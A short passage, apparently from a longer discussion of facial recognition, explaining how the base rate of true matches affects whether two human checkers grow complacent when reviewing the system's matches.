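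The temptation to loaf will also depend on how the organisation uses the system. Suppose it scans 10,000 faces in a crowd for one wanted person and wrongly matches one face in a thousand. It will produce about ten wrong matches for every right one, so both checkers will soon learn to doubt it. If investigators instead search for someone who is almost certainly in the database, most matches may be right, and each checker will have less reason to look closely at the rare wrong match.
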